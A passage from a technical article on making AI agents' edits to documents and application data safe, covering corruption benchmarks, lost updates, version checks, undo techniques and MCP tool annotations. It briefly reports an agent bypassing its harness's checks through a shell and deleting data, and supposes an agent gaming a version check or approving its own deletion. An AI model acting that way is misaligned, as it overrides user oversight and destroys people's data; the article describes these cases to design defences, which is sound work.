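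The results also varied greatly by field. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models preserved the documents almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, kept at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did worse with ordinary prose than with code. In a separate analysis, GPT-5.2 had more trouble reorganising a whole document, such as by splitting and merging it, than making local changes.

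A few large failures, round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, accounted for more than 80% of the loss. About half of Claude Opus 4.6's runs had at least one such failure by the end, so a user who checked only a few edits could easily have seen nothing wrong.

The kind of damage also changed as models improved. Missing items made up 70% to 73% of the loss in GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, where the rest came from items that were still there but wrong. Someone may notice that a ledger is shorter, but they would have to check every line to find a wrong amount.

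Longer documents were corrupted more. In a smaller test in five fields, GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. The gap grew from seven points after the first round trip to 31.5 by the end.

The harm from the unneeded files grew with the number of interactions. Without them, GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points higher after two interactions and 6.3 points higher after 20. An application that returns ten loosely related notes when the agent needs one may therefore make later edits slightly worse.

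In the main experiment, the model wrote out the edited files in its reply. The researchers also gave four models a basic set of tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python code. All four did worse with the tools:

| Model | Score after 20 interactions, without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

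This happened even though the agents with tools didn't have to open files they didn't need. The researchers suspect the extra text partly caused this, since the agents processed two to five times as many input tokens.

### Do the errors build up at a constant rate?

Claude Opus 4.6 kept 94.2% after one round trip. If it had kept 94.2% of what remained in each of the ten, it would have finished with 0.942 to the power of 10, or about 55%. It actually finished with 73.1%:

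| Interactions | Predicted at a constant rate | Measured | Loss in the latest round trip, as a share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| 6 | 83.6% | 86.8% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 74.2% | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| 14 | 65.8% | 76.3% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 55.0% | 73.1% | 1.6% |

The same calculation underestimates the final score of all 19 models, so the losses accumulate but slow down. When Laban and colleagues continued to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 to 58.7% after 100, without levelling off.

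Part of the reason is that the tasks repeat. Each environment has about seven tasks, so a run of ten round trips usually reuses some. To test the effect of repetition, the researchers had models do the same edit and its inverse ten times. GPT-5.4 finished with 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when the tasks varied. Models seem to do most of the damage when they meet a new kind of edit. The researchers expect that ten different tasks per environment would have caused greater losses.

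Differences between documents probably matter too. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 11.6% of what remains in each round trip. The average loss in the first round trip is 5.8%, the same as Opus's, but the average score after ten is about 65% instead of 55%, because the fragile documents lose most of their content early and then have less left to lose.

Neither explanation means a model becomes more careful as it works. A user who asks for something different every day shouldn't expect the losses to slow as much as they did in the benchmark.

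### Objections to the benchmark

The most serious objection concerns the tools. In Hacker News' *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a discussion of the paper, the programmer Simon Willison points out that an agent that reads a file and writes the whole file back still copies everything through the model. Modern coding agents have tools that change one passage without touching the rest. The benchmark's agents could have done this with Python, but GPT-5.4 made 45% of its edits using only code, and GPT-4.1 made 10% that way.

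Willison is right that the experiment doesn't show tools in general are useless. But better editing tools wouldn't remove all the losses, because many of the tasks affect the whole document. An agent can't split a ledger into categories by replacing one sentence. The researchers also deliberately left out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet.

The round trips are also artificial. Few people ask for an edit and then its opposite ten times in a row, and most would correct an obvious mistake before continuing. The score also covers two edits together, so we can't tell from it which one caused the damage. Someone who wants only the first edit might see less damage than the score measures.

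Other features of the test probably make the models look better than they are. In about one in six steps, the model carried out only part of the instruction, which usually makes the edit easier to reverse. The documents were also short, at most about 5,000 tokens in the main experiment.

Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the benchmark as a stress test and cautions that its simple tools don't represent commercial systems, which can check the model's work in several ways.

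Newer models have also replaced the ones in the test. The tested version of GPT-4o scored 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. At that pace, current models should do considerably better, so the 25% figure is out of date as an estimate of what a user would lose today. The patterns may last longer, especially the greater damage in long documents and the mistakes that leave a document looking normal.

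### Newer agents and office files

A different test from September 2026 suggests that newer agents still change things they shouldn't. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested Codex, Doubao and WorkBuddy on 170 edits to spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. It checked whether each agent made the requested changes and whether it left everything else unchanged.

On the 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested change but passed only 42. In the other eight, all spreadsheets, it also made a hidden worksheet visible. The fault is small and the files still worked, but a worksheet may be hidden because the recipients aren't supposed to see it.

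No agent passed any of the 50 hard tasks, each involving a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document. An agent could fail a task without badly damaging a file, because the agents also left some requested changes unfinished, and some checks require exact wording and may reject a harmless alternative.

In one spreadsheet, WorkBuddy reportedly replaced an `AVERAGE` formula with its current result, which was correct that day but would no longer update when the data changed. In a text document, it changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the existing requirement for a compliant invoice. A user who checked only the number or the new deadline would have missed these errors.

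*DocOps* (2026) similarly finds that agents do much worse on tasks that require keeping track of many steps and preserving a file's structure.

### Replacing the whole document or one part

The design of a hook determines how much text the model has to reproduce. Suppose note 118, "Lisbon trip", contains several pages of plans, and the agent has to add the name of the hotel. The notes application could offer either of these hooks:

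```
replace_note
  note_id:   "118"
  text:      (several pages, including the new hotel)

replace_text
  note_id:   "118"
  old_text:  "Hotel: not booked"
  new_text:  "Hotel: Casa Azul"
```

The model has to write out the whole note again when it uses `replace_note`, so it can change any part of it by mistake. `replace_text` requires the model to write only two short phrases, and ordinary code keeps the rest of the note exactly as it was.

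A hook that replaces a whole document can also erase content the model never received. Some tools shorten long files before passing them to the model. If the agent reads only the first half of a note and saves that as the full text, the second half is lost. Comments and formatting can be lost the same way if the reading hook returns only plain text. A developer who needs such a hook should at least make it block saves after an incomplete read.

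Anthropic's *Text editor tool* describes a partial edit much like `replace_text`. The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces, and must occur only once. If it occurs more than once, the program returns an error, and the model has to include some of the surrounding text. If nothing matches, the program changes nothing and returns a message to check the text.

The strict match can fail because the model has altered the text it is trying to match. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, by finisky, describes how models add line numbers or turn straight quotation marks into curly ones. The agent then has to try again, which uses a few more tokens but doesn't damage the file.

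Partial edits don't help when the agent misses a related passage. In another of Wu and Wu's tasks, a report's new rule counted flights as late from 15 minutes, but the agent left a flight that was 15 minutes late listed as on time elsewhere in the document.

For changes that affect a whole document, the developer can provide a hook that copies the content in code. To split the Hack Club ledger, the model could assign a category to each entry's identifier, and the hook would then move the entries. The model might still choose a wrong category, but it couldn't turn 40 dollars into 400 because it wouldn't retype the amounts.

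Letting the agent write its own code is riskier. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion says they asked a model to update the comment at the top of each source file. The model wrote a program that did this but also changed every line ending in the files.

Automatic checks can catch some of this damage. In *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, Danjou recommends the tools that programmers use to check each other's code. An accounting application could compare the number of entries and their total before and after a split, since neither should change. Asking another model whether two versions are equivalent is less reliable. On the harder comparisons in DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4's judgments explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores from the specialised programs.

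### How an agent overwrites somebody else's edit

In all of these tests, the agent had the document to itself. In a shared application, a person may edit the document while the agent is working. Suppose the agent uses `replace_note` to add the hotel, and the user corrects the flight time in the meantime:

```
10:00  The agent reads version 7:
         Flight: Friday 9:00
         Hotel:  not booked

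10:01  The user saves version 8:
         Flight: Friday 11:30
         Hotel:  not booked

10:03  The agent saves version 9:
         Flight: Friday 9:00
         Hotel:  Casa Azul
```

The user's correction has disappeared, even though the model copied version 7 accurately and made the right change. This is a lost update, an edit that disappears because someone else saved a version based on an older copy. Neither save causes an error, so the user may not find out until they arrive at the airport.

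People cause lost updates too, but agents often leave a long gap between reading and saving, when the model may consult other files or wait for the user's approval. finisky notes that other programs may change a file while the user is looking at the permission dialog.

A version check prevents this, just as it does when an agent deletes a project. Here, `based_on` is the version that the agent read:

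```
CALL
  replace_note(note_id: "118", based_on: 7, text: "...")

RESULT
  error:  "The note has changed since you read it. Nothing was saved.
           Read it again and apply your change to the new text."
```

The agent must then read version 8, add the hotel to that text and save it with `based_on: 8`. If the user has already entered a different hotel, the agent should ask the user which one is right.

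The agent must not resend its old text with the number 8, because the server would accept it and the correct flight time would be lost. A model might well try this, since changing one number is the quickest way to get rid of the error. To make this less likely, the developer can identify each version by a random code instead of a number and return the code only with the note's text. The agent then has to read the new text to get the code, though the server still can't tell whether the agent used that text.

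The server also has to compare the versions and save the change as one indivisible step. Otherwise, another save can happen between the two. Partial edits can have the same problem. Anthropic's sample code for replacing text reads the file, makes the change in memory and writes the whole file back. If another program saves the file between the read and the write, the write could erase that program's changes.

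Some editing tools make the check optional. One of them, `ctx_edit`, lets the agent supply the size, last-modified time and content fingerprint it expects the file to have, according to its source code on docs.rs. If the agent supplies these and they don't match the current file, the edit fails. An agent that leaves them out doesn't get this protection, so a shared application is safer if it makes the check compulsory.

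Partial edits already avoid many lost updates. If the agent had used `replace_text`, the hook would have changed the hotel in version 8 and kept the new flight time. If the user had changed the hotel line too, the old text wouldn't have matched the document and the edit would have failed.

But a version check for the whole note can reject too many edits. While a person is typing, the application may save a new version every few seconds, so the agent may never save anything. The developer can instead track versions separately for each paragraph, so that typing in one doesn't block an edit in another.

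### Merging simultaneous edits

Applications that let several people type at once usually merge their edits instead of rejecting them. To do this, the application records each edit as a small operation, such as inserting four characters, rather than as a new copy of the document.

Operational transformation adjusts the position of an edit to account for edits that arrived before it. Suppose the agent sends an edit to the text that starts at position 20, but the user has just inserted four characters at the beginning of the document. The server moves the agent's edit to position 24, where the intended text now starts.

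A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) gives each character a permanent identifier instead. An edit can then take the form "insert this after character c57", which still works when other text moves. Copies of the document that receive the same edits end up with the same text, even if the edits arrive in a different order. This suits applications that people also use offline.

An agent benefits from either method only if its hook sends small operations. If `replace_note` deletes all the text and inserts a new copy, it also deletes whatever the user has just typed. The developer can fix this by comparing the agent's text with the version the agent read and sending only the differences:

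```
Compared with version 7, which the agent read:
  change the hotel to Casa Azul

Compared with version 8, which is now current:
  change the hotel to Casa Azul
  change the flight back to Friday 9:00
```

If the application compares the agent's document with version 7, it finds only what the agent edited. If it compares the document with the current version, it mistakes the outdated flight time for a deliberate change and overwrites the user's correction. The application therefore has to keep version 7 until the agent has finished.

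Even a merge without conflicts can produce a wrong document. Suppose a note lists three guests for dinner, and the agent adds "Table for 3" at the bottom while the user adds a fourth guest at the top. The edits affect different lines, so the application keeps both, and the note now has four guests and a table for three. All copies of the note are identical, but the merge method doesn't account for the link between the number of guests and the table size.

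Simultaneous changes to the same text can also duplicate or lose content. If the user and the agent both replace "9:00" with "11:30", some merging methods delete the old time once but keep both insertions, leaving "11:3011:30". If the agent moves a paragraph by deleting it and inserting a copy elsewhere, a correction the user makes to the original at the same time may be lost.

A version check would have caught the dinner problem, because the agent would have had to reread the note before adding the table. Developers can combine the two approaches by merging most edits but checking the version of any passage an edit depends on. Here, the agent would send the version of the guest list along with its line about the table.

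### Actions that happen twice

An agent that retries an edit after a broken connection can also apply it twice. Suppose the agent adds the line "Taxi: 40 euros" to a list of expenses and the server saves it, but the reply gets lost. If the agent tries again, the list contains the line twice and the total is 40 euros too high.

Idempotent hooks, such as one that archives a note, are safe to repeat. Adding a line isn't idempotent, but the developer can make it so by requiring an identifier for each intended action:

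```
add_expense(list: "lisbon", text: "Taxi", amount: 40, request_id: "r-81c")
  The server adds the taxi and saves "r-81c" with the result.
  The reply gets lost.

add_expense(list: "lisbon", text: "Taxi", amount: 40, request_id: "r-81c")
  The server finds "r-81c" and returns the saved result.
  It doesn't add another taxi.
```

If the user took two taxis, the second expense gets a new identifier. The server can't recognise a repeat by its text and amount, because two separate expenses may match in both. The server should return an error if a call reuses an identifier with different arguments.

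The server has to save the identifier and the expense in one step. If it saves the expense first and crashes before saving the identifier, it won't recognise a repeated request. It also has to keep identifiers for longer than any program is likely to keep retrying.

The program around the model can create the identifier and reuse it when it retries a call automatically. But if the program gives up and reports a timeout, and the model then calls the hook again, the program may treat this as a new action and give it a new identifier. The error message should therefore say that the outcome is unknown, not that the call failed, and tell the agent to read the list before adding anything.

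Idempotent hooks still need a version check, because idempotence doesn't protect changes that other people make between a call and its retry. Suppose an agent uses an idempotent hook to set a note's title to "Lisbon". The call succeeds but the reply gets lost, and the user then changes the title to "Porto". If the program now retries the call, it sets the title back to "Lisbon".

The order of the checks matters too. After the agent's edit to version 8 succeeds, the note is at version 9, and a retry still refers to version 8. If the server checks the version first, it reports a conflict. The agent may conclude that somebody else changed the note and add its line again. A hook that adds a line to a note should therefore look for the identifier first:

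```
add_line(note_id, based_on, request_id, text):
  in one indivisible step:
    if request_id is already saved, return its saved result
    if based_on is not the current version, return a conflict
    add the line and create a new version
    save request_id with the result
  return the result
```

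## How can an application make an agent's actions reversible?

Version checks and request identifiers don't stop an agent from archiving the wrong notes, so the application also needs a way to undo the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have saved the complete earlier state, whoever reverses the action must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A log entry such as "note 118 deleted" fails the first condition because it doesn't contain the note.

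Developers can choose from several techniques:

| Technique | What the application stores | When the change becomes final | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | The deleted item, hidden from view | When the waiting period ends or someone empties the trash | Anyone with permission to restore items |
| Version history | Earlier copies of the item | When the application erases those copies | Anyone who may edit the item |
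| Undo log | The inverse of each action, with its arguments | When the application erases the log entry | The user, or the agent for its own actions |
| Staged change | The proposed change, separate from the live data | When someone applies it | The user or agent can discard it before then |
| Trial run with an approval code | A list of the affected items and a code that works once | When the server accepts the code and acts | Nobody afterwards, unless the application also keeps a copy |
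| Transaction | A set of unfinished changes | When the whole set takes effect | The program can cancel the set before then |

### Undoing a change that has taken effect

With a soft delete, the deletion hook only marks the item with a date. Lists and searches skip marked items, a restore hook removes the mark, and a background job erases items whose deadline has passed. Roboflow, a company whose software trains image-recognition models, keeps deleted projects in a Trash folder for 30 days, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026). Programs can delete and restore projects through Roboflow's API, and separate permissions control who may do so. Users can also empty the Trash immediately. If an agent can do this too, the waiting period doesn't protect against its mistakes, so a developer might offer hooks for deleting and restoring but not for emptying the trash.

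A soft delete doesn't help when an agent overwrites data. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked Railway for help after accidentally replacing a database volume. According to the reply, the 48-hour recovery period applied if the user had deleted the old volume, but apparently not if they had wiped it.

Version history makes an agent's edits reversible because the application saves a copy before each change. When a user restores version 7 of a note that is now at version 8, the application should save the old text as version 9 and keep version 8, so that the user can undo the restoration too.

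The application also has to save often enough. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox recovered text from plain text boxes but Safari didn't, and none of the three recovered text from a rich-text editor. When the page itself saved every change made in a plain text box, all three browsers recovered the final text.

An undo log stores actions instead of copies. Archiving a note in the notes application also cancels its reminders, so the log entry must include them:

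```
The agent calls:
  archive_note(note_id: "118")

Before acting, the application saves:
  action_id:  "a-502"
  undo:       unarchive_note(note_id: "118",
                             reminders: ["12 December, 9:00"])
```

To undo a whole task, the application runs the saved inverses from last to first. If the agent created a notebook and moved notes into it, for example, the application must move the notes out before it deletes the notebook.

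### Holding a change back

A staged change leaves the live data alone until someone applies it. On Railway, users can discard individual changes from a set before deploying the rest, and the company's built-in agent stages its destructive operations for review, according to Abdelwahab. In the notes application, the user could see a difference like this:

```
Notebook "Travel"
  delete:  "Packing list (old)"
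  edit:    "Lisbon trip", hotel: not booked -> Casa Azul
  create:  "Receipts"
```

The application should compute this list from the data, because a summary by the model could leave something out. It also needs a version check when it applies the changes.

For a large deletion, the hook can begin with a trial run. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, an early proposal for giving agents an undo, suggested that services preview an agent's changes this way so that the user can approve them. Adding a single-use code ties the approval to one particular list:

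```
TRIAL RUN
  delete_notes(tag: "2023", trial: true)
  returns to the agent:  {"plan": "p-77", "count": 214}
  shows to the user:     all 214 titles and the code 4821

DELETION
  delete_notes(plan: "p-77", code: "4821")
```

The server stores the list and deletes only those 214 notes, even if someone has since given the tag to others. It rejects the code if the agent uses it again, uses it for another plan or waits too long. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) similarly limits each approval to one action, one destination and one period of time. If the server returned the code to the agent, the agent could approve its own deletion, and the code would show only that a trial run had taken place. Even a properly approved deletion may be a mistake, so the application should still use a soft delete where it can.

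A transaction prevents a group of changes from being left half-finished. Suppose an agent is moving twelve notes to another notebook and the seventh move fails, leaving six notes in the new notebook and six in the old one. If the moves are part of one transaction, the database undoes the first six, so all twelve notes remain in the old notebook.

This works only if the hook contains the whole transaction. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that made each update final before returning its result, so when they then sent the `ROLLBACK` command, there was no open transaction to cancel. A developer could instead provide a `move_notes` hook that accepts all twelve identifiers. Keeping a database transaction open during a long agent task is usually impractical because it can block other people's changes while the model generates its output. Staged changes and undo logs suit those tasks better.

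### Ten actions in an email application

Some actions fall between reversible and irreversible. They are compensable, which means that a second action can repair the effect without erasing it. In an email application, a developer could sort the actions like this:

| Action | Can the application reverse it? | Suitable technique |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a message | Reversible | Undo log that records the original folder |
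| Move a message to the trash | Reversible | Soft delete |
| Edit a draft | Reversible | Version history with frequent saves |
| Merge two contacts | Reversible | Transaction, with saved copies of both contacts |
| Accept a meeting invitation | Compensable: the user can decline later, but the organiser may have made plans | Undo log that stores the decline action |
| Unsubscribe from a newsletter | Compensable: the user can subscribe again but has missed some issues | Undo log that stores the subscription details |
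| Add a filter that files incoming mail | Compensable: the application can move messages back, but the user may have missed an urgent one | Staged change that shows which existing messages match |
| Send a message | Irreversible after delivery | Delay before sending |
| Forward all new mail to an outside address | Irreversible for every message already forwarded | Staged change that the user applies |
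| Empty the trash | Irreversible | Trial run with an approval code |

Researchers disagree about whether sending a message is reversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a mistaken notification as compensable because the agent can send a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A second message can correct a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo sending everyone's salaries to the wrong person. An application can't reliably distinguish these cases, so it is safer to treat all sending as irreversible.

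Other actions are hard to classify too. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 MCP tools into five classes, from having no effect to being irreversible. When Sufi later rated 148 of them with AI assistance, he agreed with the original class for only 75 and considered 67 harder to reverse. These figures aren't an error rate, because Sufi was the only reviewer and mostly approved the AI's suggestions in batches. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, so a developer should write down those assumptions for each hook.

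### How a delay makes sending reversible

An application can't recall a delivered email, but it can wait before delivering it:

```
10:00:00  The agent calls send_message.
          The server puts the message in the outbox and returns:
            state:      "queued"
            sends_at:   "10:02:00"
            undo_with:  "cancel_send"

10:01:10  The user notices the wrong recipient and clicks Undo.
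          The server changes the state to "cancelled".

10:02:00  The server finds the message cancelled and doesn't send it.
```

The hook should return "queued", not "sent", or the agent will tell the user the message has been sent. The server has to check and change the state in one indivisible step, as with a version check.

A two-minute delay is enough only if the user is watching. An agent that answers mail overnight could hold its messages in the outbox until morning, although this won't suit urgent replies.

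The application can also delay an action until the rest of the task succeeds, rather than for a fixed time. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The system makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole task is ready to be finalized. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

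One test of Atomix used 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a later step failed. Atomix sent none of them. A system that relied on compensation sent 400, one that restored checkpoints and retried sent 200, and an agent without any protection sent all 500. In a separate test, every system delivered all 500 valid emails. Two older methods also stopped all the invalid emails, but needed more code for each tool. Atomix's protection depends on classifying tools correctly: when the email tool was deliberately given the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails.

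Holding messages back doesn't fully solve the problem when a task has two irreversible actions. If the application sends an email and the bank transfer that should accompany it then fails, the application can't recall the email.

### Research systems that undo an agent's work

Patil and colleagues argued in 2024 that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to approve it in advance. GoEX, their system for running agents' actions, therefore lets the user undo an action. When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the potential damage, for instance by letting the agent read email but not send it.

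GoEX can reverse a database change in two ways. It can ask a model to write the inverse operation and test it on a small artificial database, or it can keep a database transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change. A model-written inverse lets other people keep working, but it may be wrong. Keeping the transaction open is more reliable but reduces performance more. Patil and colleagues didn't measure how well either method worked.

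Later researchers have mostly used ordinary code to undo an agent's actions. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) pair each tool with one that reverses it, such as `book_flight` with `cancel_flight`. A developer can declare the pair in the tool's MCP definition, or a model can suggest it. The program records every call and, if retries and alternatives fail, runs the reversing tools in reverse order of the original calls.

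In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, compared with one for SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a model plans the compensation, and none for agents without either. With GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs per model are too few to rank the systems. RAC also assumes that a tool without a reversing partner has no side effects, which is dangerous because irreversible actions have no such partner.

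Chen and colleagues' Cordon avoids much of the need to undo changes by having the agent edit a shadow copy of the files and holding its messages in an outbox. When the task ends, the program checks all the changes together before applying them, so it can stop a cleanup command that would delete an unusually large number of files, even if the agent has permission to delete each one.

In 45 risky tasks, an agent without Cordon carried out the harmful action every time. Existing protections stopped 14 of these actions beforehand, and Cordon stopped all 45. The tasks were built around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so this result doesn't predict how many mistakes it would catch in ordinary use. In a separate test of five failed tasks, Cordon restored the files in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could then continue correctly in all 15 checks.

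*DeltaBox* (2026) points out that restoring files isn't always enough, because a running program may depend on the changes that the rollback removed. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine can include running programs, but in the paper's comparison this takes 0.2 to 2 seconds, compared with 10 to 100 milliseconds for files alone.

A log kept outside the application also can't show whether the server has acted. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by hiding the confirmation of a successful action from the agent. Among runs where the agent could do the task normally, it succeeded in only 47% when the confirmation was missing. Keeping a log on the agent's side raised the success rate only from 42.8% with simple retries to 43.9%. Request identifiers worked every time on the three tasks where the server recognised them. The main experiment used two small Llama models, and larger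 ones might investigate before retrying. But they would also need a way to find out what the server had done, so the application should keep the undo log and let the agent read it.

An Undo button that calls tested code is more dependable than asking an agent to restore an earlier state. Agents that work on the screen rarely undo their own mistakes. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) put agents into a wrong state and checked whether they returned to the earlier one. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seldom did so unprompted. Telling the agents to restore a particular state raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, but no model recovered every time.

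Such systems are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### When undoing a change destroys later work

Suppose an agent rewrites a paragraph on Monday and a colleague adds another on Tuesday. If the user restores Sunday's version on Wednesday, the colleague's paragraph disappears. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to undo an edit to a text file after someone else had changed it:

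| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole earlier file | Erased the later edit | Erased the later edit |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file | Refused and kept the current file | Refused and kept the current file |
| Merge, removing only the agent's edit | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one | Refused and kept the current file |

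Each result was the same for all four versions of the file. In a similar database test, reversing the creation of a table also deleted a row someone had added later. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a check that compared only those two states would have reported success.

Reversing an agent's actions is harder when several agents share an application. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes attaching an identifier to each task and recording it in every system that the task changes. The application can then find and undo one agent's changes without undoing another's. It still can't detect whether a person has relied on a change, for example by booking a train to match a meeting time the agent entered.

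*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) takes a different approach to email. Its mail system records users' actions so that an operator can repair an earlier state and replay the later actions on top of it. The system also tracks the inconsistencies that outsiders would see and tries to compensate for them.

An agent can misuse an undo hook as well. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent saved a change in Git and a colleague then saved another. The command to go back one change removed the colleague's change and left the agent's. An undo hook should therefore require a specific action's identifier, such as `undo(action_id: "a-502")`. The developer can let the agent undo only its own recent actions, and can record each undo so that the user can reverse it too.

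### Late discoveries, storage and privacy law

A user may not find a wrong amount in a ledger until the end of the year. By then, a 30-day trash folder won't help. Keeping every version for a year may be expensive, depending on what the application stores. Text takes up so little space that even in 2003, Brown and Patterson could fit days or weeks of their mail system's log on one disk. An application that stores video can keep far fewer old copies in the same space.

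One compromise is to keep fewer copies as they get older. According to Railway's *Backups*, users can schedule daily backups that are kept for 6 days, weekly ones kept for 27 and monthly ones kept for 89. Someone who uses all three schedules has at most about 13 copies. If they discover that an agent damaged the data 60 days ago, only monthly copies remain from before the damage, and the newest may be almost a month older than the damage. They would have to recover any changes made in between some other way.

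Privacy law can also require an application to erase data that would be useful for recovery. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many circumstances require a company to erase their personal data without undue delay. A soft delete alone doesn't meet this requirement, because the company still has the data. The company also has to deal with copies in old versions, undo logs and backups.

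Removing one person's data from a large backup can be difficult. A developer can encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the person asks for erasure, which makes every copy unreadable. The developer can also let backups expire on a short schedule and keep a list of erased accounts, to erase them again if an old backup is restored. This kind of erasure is meant to be irreversible, so an agent's ordinary deletion hook shouldn't trigger it.

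### Keeping recovery copies beyond the agent's authority

A backup offers little protection if the agent can delete it with the same credential as the original. The agent might delete the backup by mistake while freeing disk space, or delete the original and automatically remove its backups too, as at Railway. It could also shorten how long the application keeps old versions. Developers should leave these powers out of the agent's hooks and credentials, and make sure that the user can restore data without the agent's help, as Baude could through Dropbox.

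For databases on Railway, a community answer in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* recommends a scheduled program that sends copies to another company's storage service. A deletion on Railway then can't directly remove those copies. But if the program's storage password is in a file the agent can read, the agent may be able to delete them too. The owner can let the program add new copies but not change or delete old ones, and have the storage service erase old copies on a fixed schedule. The owner should also occasionally restore a copy to a separate test database to check that it works.

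## Who decides whether an agent may call a hook?

Undo and backups repair damage after a bad call. The model, the program that runs it, the application or the person who gave the task may also be able to stop the call before it happens. They have different information, and not all of them can block a call.

### One deletion, four places to stop it

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old trips out of the notes application. The agent finds a notebook called "Travel 2023" and outputs this call:

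```
delete_notebook(notebook_id: "nb-12")
```

The notebook holds 40 notes, and a colleague still needs six of them for an expense claim.

| Who could stop the call | What they have to go on | What they lack | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The user's request, the hook's definition and anything it has read so far | The colleague's notes, unless it looked first | Nothing; it can only decline to make the call or ask a question |
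| The program around the model | Every call in the session, the other hooks on offer and the user's settings | The contents of "nb-12" | It can block the call, ask the user or leave the hook off the list |
| The application | The notes, their owners and recent edits | The conversation, so a wanted deletion and a mistaken one look the same | It can refuse the call, whichever program sends it |
| The person | What they meant by "old trips" | Usually the identifier's meaning and the colleague's plans | Their answer counts only if the program or the application waits for it |

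None of the deciders in this table has all the facts, so the safest design uses them together. The application can return the notebook's name, the number of notes and the colleague's recent edits, which the program can show the user before it sends the deletion. The application also has to enforce the final limit, because an agent with a shell may be able to bypass the program's checks, as the PocketOS agent did when it sent its own request to Railway.

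### Four labels and their cautious defaults

The program needs some way to tell `delete_notebook` from a harmless search. Since March 2025, MCP has let a server attach tool annotations to each hook for this purpose. Four of them describe its behaviour, and the last two columns show how the developer of the notes application could fill them in:

| Annotation | What it means if true | Default | `archive_note` | `delete_notebook` |
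|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The hook doesn't change anything | False | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite data | True | False | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | True | True |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside services or content | True | False | False |

If a developer adds no annotations, the client should assume that the hook may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The annotations are also coarse. `delete_notebook` gets the same ones whether the notebook goes to the trash for 30 days or is permanently deleted right away.

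A server writes the labels for its own hooks, so a dishonest server can mark a hook as read-only even if it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. The contributors decided to call every label, or annotation, a hint. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* tells clients never to base decisions about using a hook on annotations from untrusted servers.

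This restriction matters because the labels that change a cautious client's behaviour are the reassuring ones, which a dishonest server would fake. A warning label changes little, since hooks are already treated as dangerous by default.

### What annotations can and can't do

In March 2026, contributors to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reviewed the labels in a post on its blog. The most common use of the labels is deciding when to ask for confirmation. A client might run a read-only hook from a trusted server without asking, but show a dialog before running a destructive one. A company that runs its own servers can also use the labels in automatic rules, such as one that blocks hooks with outside access once the agent has read private data.

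Many of these uses were still ideas. The post reports that no MCP client let users filter hooks by their annotations or showed the annotations in approval prompts. The closest thing in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on. The figure doesn't show how many of the others needed an agent to make changes and how many never looked at the setting.

According to the post, a label can't make a model ignore malicious text or stop a hook from deleting or sending data. For that, the contributors recommend network controls or a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. They distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which somebody enforces. A safeguard that works only when the label is true belongs in the permission system.

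Five proposals for new or related labels were open at the time. One, from GitHub and OpenAI, would describe how sensitive data is and how far to trust it. Others would mark secrets or unsafe output. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a discussion of three further labels, including `reversibleHint` for effects that someone can undo. MCPProxy, a program that sits between agents and MCP servers, planned to flag any hook whose labels suddenly change.

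### No agreed label for reversible actions

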